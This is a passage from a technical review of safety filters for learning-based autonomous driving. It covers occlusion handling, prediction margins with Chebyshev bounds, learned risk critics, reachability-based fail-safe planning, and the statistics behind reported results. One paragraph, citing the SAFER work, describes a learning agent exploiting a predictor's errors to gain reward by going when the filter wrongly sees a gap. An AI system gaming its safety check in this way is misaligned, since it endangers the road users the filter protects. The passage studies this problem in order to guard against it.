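|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m, 2 m/s | 10% | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 53%, 33.8 s |
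| 120 m, 6 m/s | 5% | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 70%, 19.1 s |
| 60 m, 2 m/s | 10% | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 80%, 8.3 s |

The filter took a quarter to a half less time than the worst-case controller. But one collision in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, so the second row doesn't confirm that the risk stayed below 5%. The permitted risks are also 500 to 1,000 times the 0.01% permitted for the left-turn filter.

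Other methods protect against every hidden road user below a certain speed. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes where an imagined hidden vehicle could go, derives speed limits from this, and plans a fallback trajectory alongside the intended one. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar check into a filter that works with any controller. The filter expands each hidden region at the obstacles' top speed and keeps the robot in states from which a backup manoeuvre would avoid all the expanded regions. This takes 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds per step, compared with 77 to 89 milliseconds for Zheng and colleagues' planner.

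Kim and colleagues prove that their filter prevents collisions with hidden obstacles under certain assumptions, but their program checks the backup manoeuvre only at separate moments, so it could miss a collision that happens between those moments. In simulations with small robots moving at up to 1 m/s, one type of robot succeeded in 86% of runs at the highest obstacle densities and another in 70%. The remaining runs ended in a collision or with no permitted command.

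A filter that accounts for hidden vehicles can still make the ride unpleasant. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car that approaches the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s while its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. From that speed it needs 25.5 metres to stop, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², so it has to slow to about 11 m/s in case a stationary vehicle is behind the crest. The car couldn't stop in time without a filter, but with one it drove normally for 2 seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a vehicle ahead. If the road was clear, it accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again.

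Nyberg and colleagues' own planner checks in advance whether each candidate trajectory would leave a safe way to stop. It slowed down early and smoothly, and the filter never had to intervene. However, they assume that the sensors correctly detect everything within view.

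## Can predicting other vehicles' motion replace the full model?

Looking up stored probabilities, as Bouton and colleagues' filter does, becomes too slow in busy traffic. A filter can instead predict where each road user will be over the next few seconds and reject any action that would take the ego vehicle to the same place. It then needs neither stored probabilities nor a transition model. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a filter for a turn at a junction without signs.

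### One manoeuvre per road user

To be certain that an action won't make a later collision unavoidable, a program would have to check every combination of actions that road users could take at every future step. If six vehicles have four actions each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations per step. Five seconds contains 25 steps of 0.2 seconds, which gives 4,096²⁵, or about 10⁹⁰, possible sequences.

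Isele and colleagues assume instead that each road user carries out a single manoeuvre, such as a left turn, for the whole period. With three possible manoeuvres each, six vehicles have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and following each combination through 25 steps takes about 18,000 checks. If the program considers only each vehicle's most likely manoeuvre, it needs 6 × 25 = 150 checks. However, the assumption rules out changes of plan, so a driver who begins to turn and then stops for a cyclist fits none of the manoeuvres. Smaller variations, such as gentle braking, must fit within a margin around each predicted position.

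In the experiments by Isele and colleagues, the filter predicts that every other car will keep its present speed, and it adds a margin around the predicted position. The margin starts at 2 metres, to allow for detection errors, and grows with the square of the time. The square makes sense because a driver who accelerates steadily at a m/s² is ½at² metres from the predicted position after t seconds. Isele and colleagues fitted the curve to recorded prediction errors and aimed for a margin of six standard deviations. The filter also predicts a path for the ego vehicle at each of three accelerations (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s²). It masks an acceleration if the ego vehicle's predicted region would overlap with another car's at any moment before the turn is complete.

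Suppose the ego vehicle must travel 12 metres to clear the path of a car that is 80 metres away and approaching at 13.4 m/s, and the required margin after t seconds is 2 + t² metres. Accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the ego vehicle is clear after 4 seconds. The other car is then 26 metres away and the required margin is 18 metres, so the filter allows the turn. At 1.0 m/s², clearing the path takes 4.9 seconds. The other car is then 14 metres away and the required margin is 26 metres, so the filter masks the action. At 0.5 m/s², the other car arrives before the ego vehicle is clear. The agent can therefore either go quickly or wait, which is always available as the fallback action because the ego vehicle starts from a standstill.

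This check is narrower than the model checker's because it follows one plan to the end and ignores later corrections, such as stopping halfway across. As a result, it rejects some turns that a correction would have made safe.

### How much risk the margin leaves

A margin gives protection only if large prediction errors are rare. Chebyshev's inequality limits how common they can be for any distribution with a known standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is the average squared error. If a share p of all errors are at least kσ in size, those errors alone contribute at least p × k²σ² to the average. Therefore p × k²σ² ≤ σ², which means

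p ≤ 1 / k²

At most one error in nine can be as large as three standard deviations, whatever the distribution of the errors. Isele and colleagues chose such a general rule because the filter fails if the error exceeds the margin at any moment of the manoeuvre. The largest error therefore matters, and the largest of many normally distributed errors isn't itself normally distributed. The standard deviation σ also has to describe this largest error, because a σ for the error at one moment would give a limit that holds only for that moment.

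Only errors in one direction are dangerous, since a car that is further away than predicted can't hit anybody. Isele and colleagues therefore halve the limit to 1/(2k²). This is correct if the distribution is symmetric, but drivers who approach a junction may well brake harder than they accelerate. A limit that holds without symmetry follows from adding a constant u to every error before squaring. If the average error is zero, the average square becomes σ² + u², and an error of at least kσ becomes at least kσ + u. The same argument as before then gives

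p ≤ (σ² + u²) / (kσ + u)²

The right-hand side has its minimum, 1/(1 + k²), at u = σ/k. For large k, this minimum is almost twice the halved limit.

Isele and colleagues give an example in which a car's position has a measured standard deviation of 5 metres. This combines a deviation of 4 metres from the driver's control and 3 metres from random noise, since 4² + 3² = 5². The margin is three measured deviations, or 15 metres. They assume that drivers protect themselves by moving two control deviations, or 8 metres, away from danger. Noise would then have to carry the car 23 metres, or 7.67 noise deviations, to take it outside the margin. The table gives the resulting limits for one car, along with two cases in which the driver is less helpful.

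| What the driver does | Noise needed | Limit if errors are symmetric | Limit for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 8 m away from danger | 23 m (7.67σ) | 0.85% | 1.7% |
| Does not react | 15 m (5σ) | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Moves 8 m towards danger | 7 m (2.33σ) | 9.2% | 15.5% |

The limits for several cars add up, so with ten cars the first row gives 8.5% and the second 20%. These are upper limits. If the noise were normally distributed, an error of five standard deviations in the dangerous direction would happen about three times in ten million, and the true figure could be anywhere between that and the limit. Lowering the limit for a single car to 0.01%, the risk that Bouton and colleagues' threshold allows for one action, would require a margin of about 200 metres, even with a helpful driver and symmetric errors. This guarantee is too weak to be much use in traffic, so the argument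 for the filter depends on its test results.

### Twenty thousand turns without a collision

Isele and colleagues trained deep Q-networks in the SUMO simulator, where a new car appeared each second with probability 0.1. The agent could wait or go with one of the three accelerations. One network received 1 for completing the turn and lost 0.1 for every time step in which another car had to brake. The other received 0.1 × (d − 10), where d was the agent's smallest distance in metres to another car, and a penalty if it ran out of time.

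Each network trained on 20,000 simulated turns without a collision. By the rule of 3, the average collision rate was probably below 0.015%, far under the Chebyshev limits. The rate was low partly because the simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model and brake when the ego vehicle pulls out in front of them.

The filter could also drive without learning, waiting while it predicts a collision and going otherwise. Over 1,000 trials, Isele and colleagues compared their networks with such a driver and tried widening its fixed margin. It did much worse than the learned policies. With a fixed margin large enough to be comfortable on an empty road, the car misses most of its opportunities to go on a busy one. The network that learned to keep its distance often let a car pass first when traffic was sparse, but in dense traffic it tended to go as soon as the filter allowed. After about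 7,000 training runs, it rarely came within 10 metres of another car, although it ran out of time more often than before.

Each trial had a 20-second limit, but the clock started only when the filter first found a safe action. Every trial therefore included at least one opportunity to go, and any earlier waiting didn't count towards the limit. A filter with far too large a margin could hold the car at the junction for minutes without causing a timeout. Long waits were probably rare because only about one new car appeared every ten seconds, but the trials don't show how the filter would perform in rush-hour traffic.

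Isele and colleagues also put the distance-keeping network on a real vehicle, which turned left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. The vehicle detected traffic with six lidar sensors and three radars. Isele and colleagues don't report how many turns it made, how close it came to other cars or whether anybody had to intervene. The test shows that the network and the filter can work with data from real sensors, but it doesn't measure their safety. The vehicle didn't learn on the road, so only the simulation tested whether the filter protects an agent while it explores.

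### Forecasting a crowd half a second ahead

Constant speed is a poor assumption for pedestrians, who can stop or turn within a step. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2021) uses Isele and colleagues' idea but replaces the constant-speed rule with recurrent neural networks. The agent turns left through a crowd in the CARLA simulator, with 5 to 30 pedestrians at the start and five more added every ten seconds. The error in each pedestrian's sensed position has a standard deviation of 1 metre.

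One network takes a pedestrian's last three noisy observations and estimates the true position, speed and direction. The other takes the same observations and predicts where the pedestrian will be half a second later. The program draws a straight line between the two positions and compares it with the ego vehicle's path, assuming the vehicle keeps its chosen throttle or brake setting. If the two come within 0.5 metres, the filter replaces the action with full braking. Each pedestrian needs only one extra prediction, and the networks take about 0.1 seconds in total.

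Mokhtari and Wagner ran 200 tests at the junction where the agents had trained and 200 at a junction with a different layout. The table gives both results in that order.

| Agent | Collisions | Out of time | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rule-based driver | 62%, 64% | 0%, 0% | 17.6 s, 18.4 s |
| Learning only | 6%, 7% | 10%, 12% | 24.6 s, 25.2 s |
| With noise correction | 4%, 4% | 8%, 10% | 25.3 s, 25.7 s |
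| With filter | 0%, 0% | 12%, 12% | 30.1 s, 30.7 s |
| With both | 0%, 0% | 8%, 9% | 28.1 s, 28.6 s |

The filter removed all the collisions and added three to six seconds to the crossing. Still, 200 runs without a crash are compatible with a collision rate of up to 1.5%.

Half a second is also a short horizon. At the speed limit of 10 m/s, the car covers 5 metres in that time but needs more than 6 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s². At that speed, the filter would react too late to a pedestrian standing in the road. It worked in the tests, probably because the agent averaged only about 3.3 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within a metre, and stayed about 7 metres from the nearest pedestrian on average.

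The pedestrians were also easy to predict. The networks learned from simulated pedestrians who were alone in the scene, so the training data had no examples of people stepping aside for each other. Mokhtari and Wagner warn that a child darting into the street could still cause a collision.

### Learning the risk instead of the motion

A network can also estimate the risk of an action directly, without forecasting anyone's path. In *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), a system developed at the delivery-robot company Nuro, a motion generator proposes several complete trajectories for the ego vehicle. A second network, the risk critic, then estimates the harm that will follow from each, giving less weight to later harm. It learns to make these estimates from simulated drives, much as Q-learning learns rewards. Because collisions are rare, the training method passes information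 about each one back through many earlier steps at once.

If at least one trajectory has a risk at or below the threshold, a policy trained to make progress chooses among those that do. Otherwise, a recovery policy trained to minimise risk takes over. A learned policy therefore chooses the fallback action too, and that action can be no better than the best proposed trajectory.

Booher and colleagues tested the system in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic. The system collided in 16.8% of scenes, compared with 18.0% for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and 41.3% for a car that always followed the generator's most probable trajectory. But it left the road in 21.7% of scenes, compared with 14.2% for the generator alone. The researchers attribute the high rates to the generator, whose small errors in direction build up until its targets lie off the road.

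A second set of results, which Booher and colleagues describe as real-world performance, comes from 30,000 difficult recorded scenes replayed in simulation. The figures appear to be relative to a policy that imitates human drivers, which scores 100 for both collisions and getting stuck. Filtering and reinforcement learning reduced the collision score to 82 and the score for getting stuck to 55. When a hand-written planner contributed extra trajectories, the score for getting stuck fell to 17, but the collision score rose to 88. Booher and colleagues say they have run such policies on public roads, but they give no figures.

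*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict collisions. During training on a simulated four-lane highway, a large language model suggests actions in place of random exploration. A much smaller one, with 0.6 billion parameters, gives each suggestion a collision score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, fixed rules take over and make the car brake, keep its lane or increase its distance. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a collision and 20,000 from safe driving.

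Equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples make training easier but distort the scores, because danger is much rarer on the road. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the predictor recognises 95% of dangerous actions and 95% of safe ones, only about one alarm in 50 would be correct. An engineer would have to choose the alarm threshold using traffic with a realistic share of dangerous moments.

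Wu and colleagues report no collision rate, but an episode ends only with a collision or after 40 seconds. In the later part of training, the average episode length was 24.9 with the language model as predictor, 24.4 with a conventional classifier and 23.3 for ordinary deep Q-learning. If these lengths are in seconds, at least 38% of episodes ended in a collision even with the language model. The learning curves show only one training run per method, so the difference between the two predictors may be due to chance. The language model also makes fewer of the decisions as training goes on, so the finished agent drives mostly without this check.

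*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much depends on the threshold. Its critic estimates whether a proposed motion will lead to a collision within a short time. If the critic's score is above the threshold, the planner proposes another motion, taking the rejected ones into account. After five corrections, it executes the last proposal, whatever the score. The table shows the results in Waymax, with progress measured relative to the human driver in the recording.

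| Threshold | Collisions missed | Alarms that were false | First warning | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 2.20% | 95.0% |
| 0.80 | 69% | 13% | 1.0 s before | 2.00% | 94.7% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 32% | 2.1 s before | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.70 | 7% | 79% | 3.7 s before | 1.47% | 77.5% |

A change of 0.1 in the threshold turns a filter that misses most collisions into one that mostly gives false alarms. The scores are also not probabilities, since only 21% of the alarms at a threshold of 0.7 were justified, rather than at least 70%. An engineer therefore can't derive the threshold from an acceptable level of risk, as one can with λ, and has to find it by experiment.

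### Prediction errors in unfamiliar traffic

A threshold found by experiment, or a margin fitted to recorded errors, holds only for traffic like that in the data it came from. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) studies 24 traffic datasets. Predictors trained on one dataset often do badly on another because the roads, the sensors and people's behaviour differ.

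In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect within a single collection of about 45,000 scenes. They trained five predictors on part of it and held back scenes of a particular kind for testing. With a random split, the error in the final predicted position was almost the same in training and test scenes. It rose by 13% on average when the test scenes had unfamiliar road layouts, and by 21% when the training scenes had few irrelevant road users and the test scenes had many.

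When Navarro and colleagues held back the scenes most relevant to safety, the position error rose by only 11%, but the share of scenes in which a predicted path ran into another road user's actual path rose by 26%. Position errors can therefore look acceptable while predictions get worse in the scenes that matter most for a filter. They can also mislead engineers choosing between predictors. With a random split, the Wayformer model predicted final positions slightly better than the much smaller AutoBot, but its predicted paths ran into other road users almost four times as often. These position errors also count only the best of six predictions for each scene, and a filter can't identify the best one in advance.

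A learning agent can make prediction errors more harmful by learning to exploit them. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAFER* that a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. Similarly, an agent that gets more reward for going early may learn to go just when the filter wrongly predicts a gap. The predictor's average error on recorded traffic would then understate its error on the actions the agent takes. Qu and colleagues let poor drivers make mistakes in simulation and train their model on the consequences, so that it has examples of bad driving as well as good. They then subtract a penalty for collision risk from each action's value instead of blocking risky actions.

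### Drivers who respond to the ego vehicle

A predictor that is accurate on recorded traffic can fail when the ego vehicle drives differently from the cars in the recording. For example, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the safety margin depends on how pedestrians behave, their behaviour depends on how the car drives, and the car's driving depends on the margin. Adding a filter can itself change how other road users behave. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that engineers usually train predictors on traffic around a car that ignores uncertainty, and that road users adjust when the car becomes more cautious.

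Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that leaves out this reaction. They used conformal prediction to choose a margin that should contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. Margins calibrated only once were about 0.54 metres, and the share of runs in which they contained the path fell to nearly zero, so the 90% figure no longer held. The car did not necessarily hit the pedestrian in the other runs, because a pedestrian who steps away from the car also leaves the predicted path.

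Their remedy is to collect 1,000 new runs after each change of driving policy and to set the next margin at

new margin = 90% margin from the latest runs + β × size of the policy change

Here β is a limit on how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to a change in the car's driving. The method starts with a margin wide enough for the first policy and shrinks it step by step. In the simulation, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres, and the method met the 90% target throughout.

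Whether other cars react to the ego vehicle also affects how safe a filter looks in a test. Guo and colleagues' planner collided in 1.68% of scenes when the other cars could respond to it, and in 2.43% when they repeated their recorded movements. For SMART, an earlier planner, the rates were 2.36% and 4.30%. Booher and colleagues also used replayed scenes, in which a car will drive into an ego vehicle that is a few metres from where the recorded one was. Simulated drivers who always brake in time make a filter look safer than it is, because they prevent collisions when it lets the ego vehicle pull out too late.

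Isele and colleagues allow for reactions only within their margin, because they assume that other drivers want to avoid a crash. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need a value for β, which is hard to establish for people on a real street. An engineer who can justify neither that assumption nor a value for β has to use predictions that cover every movement a road user could physically make.

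## What does it cost to guard against every possible movement of other vehicles?

Set-based prediction covers every movement that a road user could make within stated limits, not just the likely ones. A program uses reachability analysis to compute all the positions the road user could occupy at each moment, and the filter allows an action only if the ego vehicle's planned path avoids all of them. No program can compute these positions exactly for a realistic vehicle model, so engineers use simpler models whose predicted region is certain to contain the real one. This overestimate leaves the ego vehicle less free road but doesn't make the filter less safe.

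Wang and Althoff combine several simple models of how other vehicles can move in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*. One limits only how hard a vehicle can accelerate, brake or swerve. Another keeps it in the lanes open to it, forbids reversing and caps its speed. A third excludes positions that certain vehicles could reach only by coming illegally close to the ego vehicle. A law-abiding driver satisfies all the models at once, so the filter has to avoid only the positions that every model allows.

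Assuming a single worst case wouldn't be enough. In a scene from Wang and Althoff, a simpler filter predicts that the vehicles ahead will brake as hard as possible in their own lanes. This works for a prediction 0.4 seconds ahead, but after 1 second it misses a vehicle that has changed lanes.

### How fast the occupied region grows

Suppose a car drives along a line at speed v and can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to a. After t seconds it is between vt − ½at² and vt + ½at² metres ahead of its present position. This range is at² metres long, so doubling the time horizon quadruples its length, until the car could have stopped or reached its top speed.

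Wang and Althoff set a to 11.5 m/s² and let other drivers exceed the speed limit by 20%. The table applies these values to a car driving at the speed limit of 30 m/s. It leaves out the car's length.

| Seconds ahead | Nearest position | Furthest position | Length of region | Length without a speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 m | 13 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| 1 | 24 m | 34 m | 10 m | 12 m |
| 2 | 37 m | 70 m | 33 m | 46 m |
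| 4 | 39 m | 142 m | 103 m | 173 m |

The region also grows sideways. At 11.5 m/s², a car could in theory move across a lane 3.5 metres wide in 0.8 seconds.

If the ego vehicle follows this car at 30 m/s and plans to keep that speed for 4 seconds, it would travel 120 metres, while the car ahead could stop after 39 metres. The filter would therefore require a gap of 81 metres. A horizon of 2 seconds would require only 23 metres, but a short horizon can let a car drive into a state where no action helps, like the car heading for the cliff.

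### A manoeuvre that is always ready

The solution is to check a short stretch of intended driving together with a fail-safe manoeuvre, which takes the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. In the example, the ego vehicle could plan to keep its speed for 0.4 seconds and then brake fully. If both cars can brake equally hard, each needs 39 metres to stop, so the gap only has to cover the 12 metres the ego vehicle travels before braking. A braking delay of 0.3 seconds adds another 9 metres. The ego vehicle can therefore follow at 21 metres instead of 81, and the plan is safe for longer than 4 seconds because it ends with both cars at a standstill.

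Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, prove that a car can continue like this for a whole drive. The car starts from a standstill, and in each planning cycle the program looks for a new stretch of driving and a new fail-safe manoeuvre to follow it. If it finds both, the car drives on. If it doesn't, the car carries out the manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which is still safe because the earlier prediction covered everything that other road users could legally do. The car therefore has a safe manoeuvre even if the safe action set is empty, and it can break off that manoeuvre as soon as the program verifies a new plan.

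The manoeuvre must end in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe state, from which the car can avoid collisions for ever. Finding all such states would take too long, so the program uses a subset that is easy to check. In these states, the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop or swerve into the next lane, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop.

Weaker fallbacks can fail. Bouton and colleagues use the action with the highest probability of reaching the goal, which may still be dangerous. Hard braking can leave a car standing in the path of crossing traffic, and Wang and Althoff list a junction filter that relies on it among the methods without a guarantee. In Isele and colleagues' left turn, the car can wait at the line, but this works only until it sets off. A fail-safe manoeuvre avoids these problems because the program verifies the manoeuvre before the car enters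 a situation where it might be needed.

The same principle works with simulated robots. The *Safety Gymnasium* test tasks include a small car, which is safe once it has stopped. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) explains that a filter that simulates the fallback in advance is provably valid for these tasks. A filter that relies on a neural network's estimate of safety makes violations much rarer but has no such proof.

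### Lane changes in recorded traffic

Krasowski and colleagues tested set-based prediction on lane changes, using 5.1 hours of recorded traffic from German motorways. In each scene, which lasted about 12.5 seconds, the agent replaced one vehicle and had to reach that vehicle's final position. The agent could keep its lane or move left or right. For each choice, the filter planned a path ending in full braking and masked the choice if the path crossed any position that another vehicle could occupy. If every choice was masked, a verified cruise control kept the car in its lane at a safe distance.

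Without the filter, an agent with a recurrent network reached 95.0% of its goals and collided in 1.3% of the test scenes. With the filter, such an agent caused no collisions and reached 87.5% of its goals. For agents with a simpler network without memory, the share of goals reached fell from 97.1% to 75.4%. Agents that trained without the filter but were tested with it reached 87%, so much of the loss comes from the filter's restrictions rather than from poorer learning.

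The loss of 7.5 percentage points was measured on an easy task. The human drivers changed lanes in only about one in ten scenes, so an agent that never changed lanes could have reached roughly 90% of the goals. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the filter would allow a lane change that the car needs, for example before an exit. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent drives more cautiously than people do in dense traffic, where the predicted regions leave little free road.

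The filter also slowed training. Each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, or 49 times as long. The filtered agents needed a third as many steps, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

Wang and Althoff let the agent control acceleration and steering directly. Every 0.4 seconds, it proposes a trajectory for the next 2 seconds. The filter computes where the ego vehicle could go and subtracts every position that other vehicles could occupy. It then searches the remaining space for corridors that end in an invariably safe state, and chooses a trajectory in one of them that is as close as possible to the agent's proposal.

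Wang and Althoff prepared 2,816 motorway scenes of 40 seconds each. In 16.48% of them, the filter could not find a safe trajectory along the road from the starting state, even though a human driver had been in that position in the recording. Many drivers probably follow more closely than the filter permits. They excluded these scenes, but another driver may cut in and leave a car on the road in the same position. Their program then continues with its last verified trajectory. If that runs out, it brakes or accelerates as hard as possible, without a guarantee of safety.

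To test the filter alone, Wang and Althoff replaced the agent's proposals with random ones. The car reached its goal in 23.79% of scenes and ran out of time in 47.09%. It caused no collisions, but other vehicles ran into it in 11.51% of scenes. This figure may overstate the danger, since the other vehicles follow recorded movements and can't react to the car. The learning agent also caused no collisions during training.

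Each check took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, so the program would fall behind on a real road. Wang and Althoff expect it to run faster once they remove its Python parts.

### Waiting for an empty junction

Guarding against every possible movement has much greater drawbacks at junctions. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, used recorded traffic from three junctions in Aachen, Germany, after removing all pedestrians and cyclists. Their filter checks distances within lanes and during lane changes. It also checks the junction, where it treats each place on the ego vehicle's path as occupied from the earliest moment another vehicle could reach it. The fail-safe manoeuvre is either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate out of the junction and then stop.

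Each cell in the table gives the share of test scenes in which the agent reached its goal, followed by the share in which it caused a collision.

| Checks | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9%, 4.1% | 44.4%, 7.2% | 75.0%, 1.4% |
| Lanes only | 75.8%, 1.9% | 54.6%, 4.6% | 71.2%, 2.4% |
| Junction only | 43.3%, 4.5% | 30.4%, 4.9% | 51.7%, 2.4% |
| Both | 29.9%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.0% | 28.8%, 0.0% |

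The lane checks alone helped the agent reach its goal more often at two of the three junctions, perhaps because it had fewer bad actions to try. But preventing all collisions required both checks, and with both in place the agent failed to reach its goal in at least 70% of scenes.

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the ego vehicle mostly waits until the junction is certain to be free, because the filter ignores right of way. Suppose another car is standing at its give-way line, 4 metres from the ego vehicle's path. The study allows for accelerations of up to 8 m/s², so that car could reach that path within 1 second. The ego vehicle has to wait even though it has priority, and if both cars used this filter, they could wait for each other indefinitely.

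Right-of-way rules would make the predicted regions smaller. The urban study mentions preliminary experiments that support this, at a fourth junction where the filtered agent mostly stood still without the rules. It gives no figures, so it's unclear how many of the lost goals the rules would recover.

### Tests on real vehicles

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes early test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff later carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one of them, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swerved from side to side while a foam car stood in the lane ahead. The filter let the planner drive for 7 seconds and then stopped the BMW just before the foam car. In other experiments, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian and around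 a simulated car that cut in and braked. Each check took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these scenes.

These were simple scenes. To test the filter in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran it on the data afterwards. On the drive with the most failures, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed, equivalent to about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
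|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 3 | Yes |
| No priority rules in the filter | 33 | No |
| Numerical failure in the program | 14 | No |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. That is far less disruption than at the junctions in Aachen. However, the driver had right of way on most of the route, and missing priority rules were still the most common reason for a failed check. A route with many turns across traffic would probably cause more interventions. The filter also only observed the drive, so the human driver got through situations where a filtered car might have stayed stuck.

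None of these vehicles was learning to drive. Krasowski reports that a filter for learning agents ran in real time on an F1TENTH car, a small model racing car. She suggests EDGAR, an autonomous research vehicle, for future tests. Most such filters have run only in simulation.

### Guarantees against progress

Supporters of worst-case filters argue that probabilistic methods can estimate the chance of a collision but can't guarantee that a manoeuvre will avoid one (Althoff and Magdici, *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*). Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, accept that their guarantee depends on other people obeying the law, but consider this better than no guarantee.

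The argument for probabilistic filters is that a worst-case filter gives equal weight to movements that one driver in a million makes and movements that half of all drivers make. That is why Bouton and colleagues' rule-based driver, which allowed for full acceleration by every approaching car, took about twice as long in steady traffic as the agent with the probabilistic filter.

Worst-case filters also leave some risks, but their calculations omit them. If a probabilistic model includes drivers who run red lights, the crashes they might cause count towards the risk that λ limits. A worst-case filter that assumes all drivers obey traffic lights ignores these crashes, so its guarantee doesn't include an estimate of how often they will happen. To compare the two filters, an engineer would have to estimate how often the worst-case filter's assumptions fail, which also requires probabilities.

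The two approaches can work together. Pek and Althoff's planner bases its intended path on what other drivers will most likely do, and only the fail-safe manoeuvre has to allow for everything they may legally do. On an open road this barely restricts the car, because it can nearly always brake behind the vehicle ahead. At a junction, the car may have nowhere safe to stop once it has entered, so the planner must confirm beforehand that it can get across. Krasowski calls for research on learning agents that use both kinds of prediction. Other researchers are trying to make the regions smaller or quicker to compute. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses reachable sets learned during the drive, and *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) aims to speed up the calculation.

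### What the proof takes for granted

A proof of safety holds only if its assumptions are true, including the assumption that other drivers obey the traffic rules that the filter uses. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the prediction tool behind several of these filters, drops an assumption about a road user as soon as it detects a violation. The region that the road user could occupy then grows, which leaves the ego vehicle less room. This helps with a driver who is already speeding, but a driver who runs a red light may give no sign of it until the ego vehicle is in the junction.

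The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every road user they should. The urban study used exact positions and had no hidden vehicles. Koschi and Althoff add imaginary road users wherever real ones could be hidden, which makes the car even more cautious. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* reduces this caution by using the car's earlier observations. If a stretch of road was empty a moment ago, only a vehicle that has entered it since can be there now. Neither method helps if the sensors fail to recognise a pedestrian in plain view.

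Finally, Krasowski and colleagues warn that assuming too wide a range of motion for other road users leaves the car little room, while assuming too narrow a range makes the filter unsafe. The limits differ widely between studies. The motorway filters allow for accelerations of up to 11.5 m/s² and the urban one for 8 m/s², while the BMW tests assumed at most 5 m/s² for other vehicles, less than many cars reach in an emergency stop. The BMW tests also assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which excludes runners. Engineers can compare such limits with recorded movements, but a recording may not contain the most extreme ones.

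A high limit is the dangerous choice for the ego vehicle's own brakes. In the earlier example, both cars could brake at 11.5 m/s² and stop from 30 m/s within 39 metres. If the ego vehicle manages only 8 m/s², it needs 56 metres. That is 17 metres more than the filter calculated, so the ego vehicle hits the car ahead despite the 21-metre gap that seemed sufficient.

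## What if the model behind the filter is wrong?

Like a worst-case filter that overestimates the ego vehicle's brakes, a probabilistic filter can allow dangerous actions if its transition model is wrong.

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left at a junction where an oncoming driver has to yield. The transition model gives a 1% chance that the driver fails to yield, but the true chance is 5%. When the driver fails to yield, the ego vehicle always collides if it has accelerated, collides half the time if it has kept a constant speed, and collides one time in five if it has braked moderately. If it brakes hard, it stops before the junction and can wait there for the other car to pass.

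| Action | Goal-reaching probability in the model | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| Constant speed | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Moderate braking | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Hard braking | 1 | 1 |

With λ = 0.98, the filter allows all four actions, although only the two braking actions really meet the threshold. An agent that gets more reward for arriving early will probably accelerate, and if it does, it will crash in one turn out of 20 instead of one in 100.

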